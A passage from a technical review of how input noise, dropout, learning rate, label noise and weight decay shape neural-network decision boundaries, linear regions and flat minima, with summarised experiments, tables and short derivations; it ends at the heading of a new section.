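Thickness is the only one of these measures that depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing every logit by ten makes the boundary of a linear classifier ten times thicker. Input noise has a similar effect. For the two training points at $-1$ and $+1$, the best logit under noise is $2x/\sigma^2$, so the thickness is about $0.97\sigma^2$. It rises from 0.06 at $\sigma=0.25$ to 0.24 at $\sigma=0.5$, while the boundary stays at zero.

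### Input noise in the plane

In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) trained a network with two inputs, hidden layers of 50 and 10 units, and one output on 31 points in the plane. A straight line would almost separate the two classes, but the network had 671 weights and learned a complicated boundary with steep transitions. Reed and Marks then replaced each point with 30 noisy copies at $\sigma=0.1$ and trained again from the same initial weights. The new boundary was simpler in most places and the transitions were more gradual, although a few kinks remained. With 5 or 10 copies per point, the boundary was still complex.

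The experiment used 30 noisy copies of each training point so that the resulting 930 points would outnumber the weights. Five or ten copies give only 155 or 310 points, which probably left the network enough freedom to bend its decision boundary around individual copies. The copies also stayed the same throughout training, whereas ordinary input noise is redrawn as training proceeds.

The network trained on noisy copies also had a longer run, processing about 2.3 million examples compared with 22,444 for the other. Reed and Marks suspect that the kinks might not have formed in a shorter run, in which case the comparison understates the benefit of noise. They judged the result by eye on a single small dataset, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure its size.

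A variation of the experiment used the 31 original points for training and 930 noisy copies as an artificial validation set. The error on these copies was lowest after 165 passes through the data, while the network took 1,365 passes to converge. Noisy copies can therefore indicate when to stop training, even if the network never trains on them.

Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, counted the pieces of the decision boundary exactly instead of judging its complexity by eye. They trained networks with two hidden layers on two artificial datasets and averaged the results over ten runs. On two interleaved spirals, networks with 30 units per layer had an average of 377 boundary pieces when trained without noise and 272 when trained with it. The number of linear regions fell from 1,915 to 1,493, and test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 99.15%. The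 noise had a strength of 0.01, roughly the gap between the spirals. The standard deviation between runs was about 30 boundary pieces, so the difference is much too large to be chance. Some of the gain in accuracy arose because the networks trained without noise sometimes failed to learn the spiral shape.

On the other dataset, a three-by-three grid of Gaussian clusters, Piwek and colleagues used networks with ten units per layer. The average count was 43 pieces without noise and 41 with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Every network classified the test data perfectly. Noise had little to simplify because ordinary training already gave a simple boundary.

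In both experiments, the sum of squared weights was larger with noise than without it (322 against 283 on the spirals). The equivalence between input noise and weight decay in linear regression therefore does not carry over to these networks.

With weight decay, the number of boundary pieces rose early in training, then fell and settled. Without weight decay, the count stopped changing once the network had fitted the data, although the weights kept growing. Piwek and colleagues find the effect of weight decay surprising, because shrinking a ReLU network uniformly leaves its pieces where they are. A likely explanation is that the loss counteracts the shrinkage unevenly during training, which changes the shape of the network's function as well as its scale.

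### Why dropout creates more linear regions

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, also used two spirals. They trained two networks with three hidden layers of ten units, one without dropout and one with $q=0.8$. Both networks classified every test point correctly. The network trained with dropout divided the plane into many more linear regions, and the lines between them ran in similar directions and were concentrated near the decision boundary. They found the same pattern in a two-dimensional slice through the space of MNIST images.

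In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) measured the increase in linear regions under dropout on a regression task, so their networks have no decision boundary. They fitted functions of two variables with networks of one to ten hidden layers. On a function with several peaks and valleys, networks trained with dropout had 4.1 times as many linear regions at $q=0.9$ as similar networks without dropout, and 3.5 times as many at $q=0.8$. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights cut the number of regions, to 0.28 times the original at its strongest setting, but strong penalties also made the fit worse.

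This is compatible with the smoother functions that dropout produces in other experiments, because a function with more linear regions can bend less sharply between them. Suppose a network approximates $y=x^2$ between 0 and 1 with straight segments of equal width. With two segments, the slope jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 at the only kink. With ten, each kink raises the slope by just 0.2, so the curve is smoother.

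Experiments in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) support this explanation. As networks grew past the size at which test error peaks, neighbouring linear regions became more alike, and both the function's nonlinearity and harmful overfitting decreased. Counting every region equally does not capture these changes, so the count is an unreliable measure of complexity for large trained networks.

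Dropout tends to produce redundant units, which probably accounts for the extra regions. Zhang and Xu proved, for a simple case, that merging two units' kinks lowers the dropout penalty. Complete merging would reduce the number of regions, but in practice training stops before the units become exact copies. Near-copies switch on along almost the same line, so they add a thin region and barely change the function. Groups of near-copies would also produce the nearly parallel lines in Zhang and Wu's plots.

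Plate and colleagues' results also show that dropout lets the weights grow. They calculated the range of values that each unit's weighted sum could take, which depends only on the weights and the range of the inputs. With dropout, this range was 13 to 15 times wider on average. The ranges compound from layer to layer, so individual weights grew by a much smaller factor.

### Regions that contain data

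The position of the linear regions matters as well as their number. According to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), recent experiments found that the number of regions near the training data drops late in training, while the network becomes more robust to small changes to the input.

Zhang and Wu tested whether the decision boundary passes through the regions that contain data. For each of 1,000 test images, they took the linear region around it and searched for points that the network assigns to each of the ten classes. If they found only one class, the boundary did not cross the region. The table gives the average number of classes per region.

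| Network and data | Learning rate $\eta$ | Classes, no dropout | Classes, dropout | Accuracy, no dropout | Accuracy, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.001 | 1.116 | 1.012 | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.0001 | 8.766 | 1.048 | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 7.811 | 2.901 | 68.2% | 69.2% |

On MNIST, dropout almost removed the decision boundary from these regions at both learning rates. Raising the learning rate tenfold without dropout had nearly the same effect, which left little for dropout to improve. Both dropout and the larger learning rate also made the directions of the borders between regions more alike. But the network whose regions contained almost nine classes was slightly more accurate than the one whose regions contained barely more than one, so the number of classes per region is a poor guide to accuracy.

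The number of classes in a region gives little information about how close the decision boundary is to an image. Zhang and Wu searched within each region for the point with the highest probability for each class. In the fully connected networks, with and without dropout, the farthest of these points was on average 24 to 26 from the test image. That is almost half the longest possible distance in the input space, and most points in that space look nothing like a digit. An image can therefore be far from any boundary even when its region contains nine classes.

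### Boundary volume as dropout varies

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured the boundary much closer to the data. They drew 100,000 random points around training images, changing each pixel by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or by 0.05 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. For each point, they tried to change the predicted class by shifting every pixel by 0.002 or 0.003 in the direction that raises the loss. The share of points where this succeeds is roughly proportional to the volume of boundary near the data. The method can miss a boundary that is within reach, so this is a lower estimate.

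They also measured the boundary between classes. They took pairs of training images from different classes, found where the boundary crosses the line joining each pair, and repeated the procedure around those crossing points. This second volume is larger when the boundary between the classes twists more.

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Burfitt and colleagues applied dropout only to the last hidden layer, varied $q$ from 1 down to 0.5, and trained ten networks per setting. Some networks used SGD and others used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

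| Network and data | $q$ with best accuracy | Boundary near the data | Boundary between classes, as $q$ falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST, SGD | lowest tested | shrinks throughout as $q$ falls | grows |
| Convolutional, MNIST, Adam | about 0.6 | smallest at 0.7 | grows |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 0.6 to 0.7 | smallest near 0.7 | grows slightly |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 to 0.7 | smallest at 0.7 to 0.8 | grows slightly |
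| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | about 0.9 | smallest at 0.85 to 0.9 | shrinks |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | about 0.9 | smallest at 0.85 to 0.9 | grows |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | where the last column peaks | shrinks throughout as $q$ falls | grows, then shrinks |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | about 0.9, 0.75 and 0.65 | rises and falls | smallest at the same three values |

In the convolutional networks, boundary volume near the data was smallest at or slightly above the keep probability that gave the best accuracy. In their abstract, Burfitt and colleagues describe boundary volume as inversely proportional to accuracy in these networks, but their results support this only approximately, and only for the boundary near the data. The boundary between classes grew with more dropout in all four cases, so the more accurate networks had more boundary there. This is consistent with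 Zhang and Wu's plots, in which regions are crowded around the decision boundary.

Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. Burfitt and colleagues argue that the best accuracy always coincides with a turning point in one of the two volumes, but they count both minima and maxima in either volume, so a match is easy to find. The three accuracy peaks on CIFAR-10 look more like random variation than a real effect of dropout.

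Burfitt and colleagues usually trained for longer at higher dropout rates, because those networks needed more time to fit the data. For example, the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 trained for 30 passes through the data without dropout and 80 at $q=0.5$. Some of the change in the boundary may therefore come from longer training.

### Thickness under weight decay and learning rate

Yang and colleagues trained several types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The boundary was thinnest without weight decay, thicker with the standard $\lambda=0.0005$, and thickest with mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. The effect of weight decay is what the formula for linear classifiers predicts, since smaller weights give a thicker boundary.

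The boundary also became thinner within a single run each time Yang and colleagues reduced the learning rate. They started with $\eta=0.1$ and divided it by ten after 100 and again after 150 passes through the data. The boundary probably thins because the training loss drops when the steps become smaller, and a lower loss requires larger logits.

Networks with thicker boundaries were more robust to 15 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and bad weather. Thickness was a weaker predictor of accuracy on clean images. In one comparison, accuracy was 94.3% with standard weight decay, 93.8% with mixup, 91.8% without weight decay, and 89.9% with a much smaller initial learning rate of 0.003.

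Yang and colleagues tested a variant of mixup that sometimes replaces one of the two images with pure noise and gives the noise its own class. This made the boundary thicker than ordinary mixup did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 78.5% to 83.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points on corrupted images and fell by 6.1 on clean ones.

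### From the plane to real data

The table puts the main measurements side by side.

| Source | Change in training | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and Marks | 30 noisy copies, $\sigma=0.1$ | 31 points in the plane | simpler boundary by eye, a few kinks left |
| Piwek and colleagues | input noise | two spirals | boundary pieces 377 → 272 |
| Piwek and colleagues | input noise | nine Gaussian clusters | boundary pieces 43 → 41 |
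| Zhang and Wu | dropout, $q=0.8$ | two spirals | more linear regions, crowded at the boundary |
| Zhang and Wu | dropout | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | boundary crosses fewer regions that contain data |
| Plate and colleagues | dropout, $q=0.9$ | regression on two inputs | 4.1 times as many linear regions |
| Burfitt and colleagues | dropout, $q$ from 1 to 0.5 | three image sets, convolutional networks | less boundary near the data up to a point, more between classes |
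| Yang and colleagues | weight decay | CIFAR-10 | thicker boundary |
| Yang and colleagues | cuts in the learning rate | CIFAR-10 | thinner boundary |

None of these experiments varies noise, dropout, learning rate and weight decay together. Zhang and Wu combined dropout with two learning rates, and Plate and colleagues combined it with a penalty on absolute weights, but they reported the average effect of each setting, not how the two interact. The toy evidence therefore covers individual methods much better than combinations.

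The clearest result in two dimensions is that input noise simplifies the decision boundary, but this is also the result least likely to carry over unchanged to images. Thirty noisy copies of a point can fill its neighbourhood in two dimensions, but they leave almost all of it empty when the input has hundreds of pixels. Piwek and colleagues' exact count cannot settle whether the result carries over, because the computation is impractical for large networks and high-dimensional inputs.

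Measurements of dropout on images partly agree with the toy plots. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropout kept the boundary out of regions containing data, but the effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, where an average region still contained almost three classes.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) shows that decision boundaries can differ greatly even between two image datasets. Changing a network's prediction took much larger changes to MNIST digits than to CIFAR-10 images. Its search found more than 50 independent directions that led to a misclassification for every CIFAR-10 test image, but fewer than 30 for over 95% of the MNIST digits. The boundary was also more curved overall on CIFAR-10. Results from MNIST alone, which supplies much of the evidence on dropout, may therefore not apply to photographs.

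Two-dimensional pictures of large networks need particularly careful interpretation. *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (Yao, 2022) plots the boundary between cats and dogs for a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using the two directions in which the last layer's features vary most. Late in training, when the network classified about 99.5% of the training images correctly, cats and dogs still overlapped in the plot and the boundary had blurry patches. By the end, the boundary was almost straight and the network classified every training image correctly, but it still misclassified about 13% of the cats in the test set.

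A straight line in such a plot does not imply a simple boundary between images, because earlier layers can bend the input space in complicated ways. Yao's method also smooths the plot by colouring each point using the average features of the nearest training images. Clean separation in the plot did not reliably indicate good test performance either. With a constant learning rate of 0.0001, the network separated the training cats and dogs cleanly, but many test images lay on or across the boundary.

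## How does the learning rate regularise, and does it change what dropout does?

Zhang and Wu found that raising the learning rate tenfold changed the linear regions of their MNIST network nearly as much as adding dropout did. The learning rate regularises by influencing which of the many low-loss settings of the weights gradient descent reaches, not through an explicit penalty, since it does not appear in the loss. Gradient descent with large steps cannot settle in sharply curved minima, and with any finite step size it follows a slightly different path than it would with infinitely small steps. The learning rate also affects how much of dropout's benefit comes from its penalty and how much from the randomness it adds to the training steps.

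### Steep minima become unstable

Near a minimum, a smooth loss looks like a bowl. With a single weight $w$, measured from the bottom, the loss is $L=\tfrac{h}{2}w^2$, where the curvature $h$ sets how sharply it rises. The gradient is $hw$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta h w=(1-\eta h)\,w.$$

The weight approaches the minimum if the factor $1-\eta h$ lies between −1 and 1. If $\eta$ exceeds $2/h$, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. At $\eta=0.1$ this happens wherever the curvature $h$ exceeds 20.

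| Curvature $h$ | Factor per step at $\eta=0.1$ | Distance from the minimum after 10 steps, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 2.6 |

With many weights, the limit applies to the direction in which the loss curves most. A real loss is not an exact bowl, so a run that cannot stay in a sharp minimum may bounce out instead of diverging, and continue until it reaches a flat minimum, a low-loss setting of the weights around which the loss rises slowly.

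The two-weight network $f(x)=vwx$ shows which solutions this excludes. If it is trained on the single point $x=1$, $y=1$ with squared loss, every pair with $vw=1$ fits perfectly, and the largest curvature at such a pair is $v^2+w^2$. This is 2 for the weights $(1,1)$ and about 100 for $(10,0.1)$, so at $\eta=0.1$ gradient descent can settle at the first pair but not the second.

Both pairs compute the same function, so here the learning rate only determines which pair training settles on. But it can also restrict the function itself. For any slope $s=vw$, the curvature $v^2+w^2$ is at least $2|s|$, so if the target at $x=1$ were larger than $1/\eta=10$, no weights that fit it would be stable.

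Practitioners often start with a large learning rate and reduce it later. After the reduction, sharper minima become stable again, but the smaller steps tend to stay in the region that the large steps reached. This fits the CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues, where a much smaller initial learning rate gave lower accuracy. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because a smaller learning rate also moves the weights less in the same number of steps.

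### Finite steps follow a modified loss

Stability only matters close to the limit. Below it, the learning rate still has an effect, which Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived with backward error analysis, a technique from numerical analysis. They compared gradient descent with gradient flow, the smooth path that infinitely small steps would trace, and asked which altered loss has a gradient flow that passes close to the actual steps. To first order in $\eta$, it is

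$$\tilde L = L+\frac{\eta}{4}\,|\nabla L|^2.$$

The derivation takes a few lines. Follow the gradient flow on $L$ for a time $\eta$. The gradient changes along the way, so the weights move by

$$-\eta\nabla L+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2\!L\,\nabla L+O(\eta^3).$$

A gradient descent step contains only the first term. Gradient flow on $\tilde L$ has an extra velocity of $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla^2\!L\,\nabla L$, which cancels the second term over a time $\eta$. One step on $L$ therefore matches the flow on $\tilde L$ up to an error of order $\eta^3$.

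For the bowl with $\eta h=0.2$, one step multiplies the weight by 0.800, while flow on $L$ multiplies it by 0.819 and flow on $\tilde L$ by 0.803. At $\eta h=1.5$, the step multiplies the weight by −0.5, but flow on $\tilde L$ multiplies it by +0.07, because a flow never overshoots the minimum. The modified loss is therefore a good approximation when the learning rate is far below the stability limit, but not when it is close to the limit.

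Measurements also support the coefficient $\eta/4$. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimated it from the gap between actual training steps and the gradient flow, without assuming its value. The coefficient applies to plain gradient descent. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) analyses Adam and the similar optimiser RMSProp separately.

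Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the result to mini-batches. If $L_i$ is the loss on mini-batch $i$ of $B$, the modified loss is

$$\tilde L = L+\frac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2+\frac{\eta}{4B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}|\nabla L_i-\nabla L|^2.$$

The last term penalises disagreement between mini-batches. It favours weights at which every batch has a similar gradient.

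The full gradient is zero at any minimum of $L$, and if the network fits every example exactly, each batch gradient is zero too. The modified loss is therefore the same at every perfect fit. The penalties affect the path the weights take, and so which perfect fit they reach, but don't move them after that.

### Label noise keeps the gradient alive

Random noise on the training targets closes that gap. Such noise adds only a constant to the average squared loss, so An had ruled out any benefit from it. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same noise does regularise when the training steps are finite.

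Suppose each step uses one example and a fresh noisy target $y+\tau z$, where $z$ has mean zero and variance 1. On an example that the network fits exactly, the error is $-\tau z$ and the gradient is $-\tau z\,\nabla_w f$, where $\nabla_w f$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Its squared length averages $\tau^2|\nabla_w f|^2$. Putting this into the modified loss gives a penalty of

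$$\frac{\eta\tau^2}{4}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|\nabla_w f(x_i)|^2,$$

which does not vanish at a perfect fit. Blanc and colleagues proved that, among weights with zero training error, this training procedure is attracted to exactly those that locally minimise the sum. Their informal summary scales the effect with the standard deviation of the noise, but the calculation gives the variance.

In the two-weight network the sum is $v^2+w^2$, so label noise slowly moves the weights from $(10,0.1)$ towards $(1,1)$. It has the same effect there as weight decay of strength $\eta\tau^2/2$.

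Blanc and colleagues tested the theory by fitting 12 points on a line with a two-layer ReLU network. Without label noise, five random starting points gave five different curves, all passing through every point. With label noise, training first reached almost zero error and then, much more slowly, moved to a simpler curve. In one run, the final curve had a length of about 4.3 with noise and 5.2 without. They also tried to recover a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training fitted the measurements with or without label noise, but the error on new measurements went to zero only with it.

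The effect requires at least two trained layers. If the network trains only its output weights, $\nabla_w f$ is the vector of hidden activations, which does not depend on those weights, so the penalty is constant.

Wind's *Implicit bias by large learning rate* shows the effects of both large steps and label noise in a small experiment. The inputs have 30 random coordinates, and the target is the square of the first. A network with 100 hidden units, each squaring a weighted sum of its inputs, trains on 200 points with full-batch gradient descent, so there is no mini-batch noise.

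| Training | Mean squared error on new points |
|---|---|
| Always predict 1 | 1.97 |
| $\eta=0.01$ | 0.40 |
| $\eta=0.03$ | about 0.40 |
| $\eta$ just below 0.096, where training diverges | close to zero |
| $\eta=0.03$ with label noise of standard deviation 1 | 0.01 |

At $\eta=0.03$, the run without label noise converged in about 1,000 steps, while the run with noise took 100,000. Wind explains that the penalty's strength and the size of each step are both proportional to $\eta$, so the number of steps required for the penalty to take effect grows like $1/\eta^2$.

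The result held for different random seeds, but Wind warns that it depends on the number of hidden units and the scale of the initial weights. The network solved the task at $\eta=0.01$ without noise when its output was divided by 100 at the start. Neither large steps nor label noise helped on a separate classification task.

### Do flat minima explain generalisation?

Zhang and Xu point out that, with squared loss and zero training error, the average of $|\nabla_w f|^2$ over the examples is the curvature of the loss summed over all directions. Label noise therefore favours flat minima, as the stability limit does. Many researchers have proposed that flatness is why training with large steps and small batches generalises well.

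Some evidence links flatter minima to better generalisation. Wei and colleagues cite experiments by Keskar and others in which small-batch training reached flatter minima than large-batch training and did better on new data. Zhang and Xu found that dropout led to flatter minima and higher test accuracy in four kinds of network. The gain in accuracy ranged from 0.6 percentage points for a fully connected network on MNIST to 20.6 for a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 34.1% to 54.7%.

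Flatness cannot determine generalisation by itself. In the two-weight network, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ make identical predictions on every input, yet the second minimum is 50 times as sharp as the first. Any ReLU unit can be rescaled in the same way, because multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged.

Zhang and Xu reduced this problem by measuring how the loss rises along random directions rescaled to match the size of the network's weights. Their link between flatness and better accuracy is still only a correlation. Dropout also aligned the hidden units and simplified the function the network learned, and either change could explain the better accuracy without flatness.

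Flatness seems most likely to matter where it restricts the function itself. In the two-weight network, the flattest parametrisation of a function with slope $s$ has curvature $2|s|$, so favouring flat minima favours small slopes. Whether that helps depends on the target. This preference suited Wind's regression target but not the classification task.

More recent evidence has not settled the question. In 2026, Rudoler and colleagues again found that stronger implicit gradient penalties went along with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that explicitly adding the gradient penalty to the loss improved generalisation further in the earlier studies, which is better evidence that the penalty itself is useful. But in Zhang and Wu's MNIST networks, the larger learning rate removed most of the boundary from the regions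 containing data without improving accuracy.

### A smaller learning rate can give a straighter boundary

One theoretical result seems to point the other way. Frei, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained by SGD, comes reasonably close to the accuracy of the best straight boundary even when many labels are wrong. The result holds for any width and any starting weights.

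Their experiments used two Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$, with a gap between them. They flipped the label of every point within a chosen distance of the vertical axis, and a random 10% of the other labels. The best straight boundary is the vertical axis. The best possible boundary consists of three vertical lines, because the flipped points form a strip on each side of the axis.

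The network had 1,000 hidden units and trained on one new example per step for 20,000 steps. At $\eta=0.001$ its boundary was almost perfectly straight, even when the best straight line misclassified 40% of points. At $\eta=0.1$ the boundary was a distorted version of the same line, and its shape varied with the random starting weights. Accuracy was essentially the same at both rates, but it varied less between runs at the smaller rate.

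This does not conflict with the regularising effect of large steps, because the setting has no set of perfect fits to choose from. Each example is new, and many labels are random, so the loss can never reach zero. Gradients from single examples stay large, and the weights keep jittering around an average solution. For the bowl with gradient noise of variance $s^2$, the jitter has variance

$$\frac{\eta s^2}{h(2-\eta h)}\approx\frac{\eta s^2}{2h}.$$

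Cutting $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the typical jitter about ten times smaller. A small learning rate averages over many recent examples, so the final weights lie close to the average solution. With a large one, they depend more on where the jitter left them when training stopped. When Frei and colleagues trained on batches of 32 instead of single examples, the boundary also varied less between runs, which they attribute to averaging.

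The runs also differed in how far their weights could move. Over 20,000 steps, the learning rate times the number of steps is 20 at $\eta=0.001$ and 2,000 at $\eta=0.1$. The boundary at $\eta=0.001$ may be straight partly because that network was still early in training, when networks often behave like linear classifiers.

The straight boundary was not the best one, either. These networks had no bias terms in their hidden units, so doubling an input doubles the output, and every point on a ray from the origin gets the same class. They therefore cannot represent a boundary made of three parallel lines. When Frei and colleagues added trainable biases and also trained the output weights, the network came close to the best possible accuracy, but only when the starting weights had a suitable scale.

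### Separating dropout's penalty from its noise

Dropout makes each step noisy, as label noise does, but it also adds an explicit penalty. Wei and colleagues showed that this noise helps small language models, then tried to replace dropout by imitating the noise and the penalty separately.

For the explicit effect, they took the single-layer penalty from the expansion and summed it over all layers. For the implicit effect, they used the part of the loss that is linear in the dropout disturbance. That part averages to zero, so its gradient is zero-mean noise, which they added to each step. The table gives perplexity on held-out text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

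| Training method | LSTM, Penn Treebank (0.9 million tokens) | Transformer-XL, WikiText-103 (103 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 | 29.45 |
| Tuned penalty on squared weights | 112.0 | – |
| Dropout's approximate penalty alone | 84.5 | 24.12 |
| Approximate penalty plus artificial noise | 73.0 | – |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 | 23.39 |
| Dropout averaged over 4 patterns | worse than ordinary dropout | 23.14 |

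On the small text collection, the penalty alone achieved about 70% of dropout's reduction in loss, and the noise accounted for the rest. On the large collection, averaging over dropout patterns did no harm, so the noise's implicit effect had disappeared. When training used a fifth of the large collection, perplexity was 46.1 with one or two patterns and 47.4 with four. The randomness of dropout therefore seems to help mainly when data are scarce.

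The exact form of the penalty mattered. When Wei and colleagues removed the factor that puts most weight on uncertain predictions, so that every output counted equally, the best perplexity on Penn Treebank was 108.8, hardly better than with a penalty on squared weights. Rudoler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on MNIST in 2026. They fitted a single weight-penalty coefficient to networks trained with dropout, but it explained little of the networks' behaviour, and retraining with that penalty instead of dropout did not recover their test performance.

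### The learning-rate term in dropout

Zhang and Xu combined dropout's penalty with the finite-step correction. For squared loss and dropout on the last hidden layer, the average path of the weights follows

$$\tilde L = L+R+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E\,|\nabla L_{\text{drop}}|^2,$$

where $R$ is the dropout penalty, $L_{\text{drop}}$ is the loss under one random pattern, and the average runs over patterns. As $\eta$ shrinks to zero, the last term vanishes and $R$ stays. This distinguishes dropout from mini-batch noise, whose whole effect disappears with the learning rate.

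The average in the last term splits into the squared length of the average gradient and the scatter of the gradients around it:

$$\mathbb E\,|\nabla L_{\text{drop}}|^2=|\nabla(L+R)|^2+\mathbb E\,|\nabla L_{\text{drop}}-\nabla(L+R)|^2.$$

A larger learning rate therefore penalises weights at which different dropout patterns give very different gradients.

Zhang and Xu tested the term by training a nine-layer convolutional network with dropout on the first 1,000 images of CIFAR-10, using the whole set at each step. In one series of runs they varied the learning rate $\eta$. In the other they kept it at 0.005, added an explicit penalty of $\frac{\kappa}{4}|\nabla L_{\text{drop}}|^2$ and varied $\kappa$. Test accuracy peaked at nearly the same value of $\eta$ in the first series as of $\kappa$ in the second, and equal values of $\eta$ and $\kappa$ gave similar ratios of loss to squared gradient.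 A larger learning rate thus had much the same effect in this network as an explicit gradient penalty.

They then compared the two terms on their MNIST network, where $R$ alone had matched dropout's test accuracy, at learning rates of 0.005 and 0.05. Training with only the learning-rate term barely improved on plain gradient descent. They also removed each term from dropout training by subtracting it from the loss, and the results were consistent with this comparison. Training with $R$ led to flatter minima than training with the learning-rate term, even though the learning-rate term directly penalises steep places in the loss surface.

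### Very wide networks

In October 2025, Chizat and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for very wide networks. They start from the fact that dropout uses each random switch twice, multiplying the unit's output in the forward pass and the gradient that updates the unit's weights in the backward pass.

The penalty comes from using the same switch in both places. For the last hidden layer and squared loss, the gradient for the outgoing weight $v_j$ is $(\tilde f-y)\,r_jh_j$, where $r_j$ is the random factor of unit $j$ and $\tilde f$ is the noisy output, which itself contains $v_jr_jh_j$. Since $r_j^2$ averages $1/q$, the average gradient is

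$$(f-y)\,h_j+\frac{1-q}{q}\,v_jh_j^2,$$

and the second term is exactly the gradient of the dropout penalty. With independent switches in the two passes, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and the second term disappears.

Chizat and colleagues separate dropout's effects into noise in the forward pass, random masking of the gradient, and the penalty. They study two-layer networks as the width $m$ grows, with the output scaled so that each unit contributes about $1/m$ of the total. The penalty remains in the limit only if the learning rate is at most of order $1/m$ and the keep probability $q$ is also of order $1/m$. At larger learning rates and fixed $q$, dropout becomes equivalent to computing the gradient without dropout, then updating a random subset of the units with steps enlarged by $1/q$.

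This random masking may let individual units take steps that would exceed the stability limit if every unit took them at once. In a wide network, most of the curvature that makes large steps unstable comes from many units moving the output together. If a random tenth of the units move ten times as far, the output changes by about the same amount as when all units move.

The theory fitted the experiments well, with some qualifications. Chizat and colleagues compared five methods on a network with 4,000 ReLU units, trained to distinguish handwritten 4s from 7s with a base learning rate of 0.25 and keep probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9.

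| Method | What it contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | no dropout | baseline |
| Switches in the forward pass only | forward noise | no better than without them, or worse |
| Switches in the backward pass only | gradient masking | almost matches dropout |
| Independent switches in both passes | forward noise and masking | no better than masking alone, or worse |
| Same switches in both passes | ordinary dropout, with the penalty | best |

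The three methods that masked the gradient had the same curves early in training, so masking accounts for dropout's faster start. But ordinary dropout still did better than independent switches, and the two differ only in the penalty. At this width and learning rate, the penalty had become less important but still had an effect.

In a second task, a wide network learned to imitate a small one with 15 units. The weights followed nearly the same paths under dropout as under gradient masking, as the theory predicts. Plain gradient descent and masking performed about equally well and both beat dropout, so forward noise was harmful in this task.

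### What would reconcile the two accounts

The two groups may be describing different parts of the same range. A rough calculation compares the sizes of the effects. Take $m$ units in the last hidden layer, each with output and outgoing weight $1/\sqrt m$, so that together they produce an output of 1. The dropout penalty is then

$$\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{1}{2m}.$$

If the network's current error on an example is $e$, masking the gradient adds

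$$\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{\eta e^2}{4}$$

to the learning-rate term. The penalty shrinks with width and does not depend on the error. The masking term does not depend on width, and it shrinks as the network fits the data. They are equal when $e^2=2/(\eta m)$, whatever the keep probability.

With the settings of Chizat and colleagues, $\eta=0.25$ and $m=4{,}000$, the masking term is larger until the error falls to about 0.045. With Zhang and Xu's settings, $\eta=0.005$ and $m=1{,}000$, it is larger only while the error exceeds about 0.63, which is probably a short part of training. Using a separate dropout pattern for each example would shrink the masking term further through averaging. These error thresholds are only indicative, because the calculation treats one example with squared loss and ignores the training of earlier layers, but they differ greatly between the two settings.

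The length of training also matters. The wide-network results apply to a fixed amount of training as the width grows. If training continues long after the network has fitted its data, a weak penalty can still determine which solution the network reaches, since nothing else then moves the weights consistently in one direction. Zhang and Xu trained on 1,000 images, which a network of 1,000 units fits easily, and their aligned units appeared in long runs.

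Wei and colleagues' results only partly fit this picture. Averaging over dropout patterns, which keeps the penalty but removes the noise, hurt performance on small text collections. Performance on MNIST also suffered when they used independent switches, which keep the noise but remove the penalty. Both parts of dropout can therefore be useful, but width, learning rate and error do not obviously predict that the implicit effect disappears with more data.

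A direct test would compare the five methods and the explicit penalty on the same data at different widths, learning rates and training lengths. If the calculation is right, the advantage of shared over independent switches should shrink as $\eta m$ grows and return in long runs that reach zero training error. Chizat and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST at one width and one learning rate, and Zhang and Xu varied the learning rate at one width, so neither set of experiments can confirm or rule this out.

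## What happens when noise or dropout is combined with weight decay?
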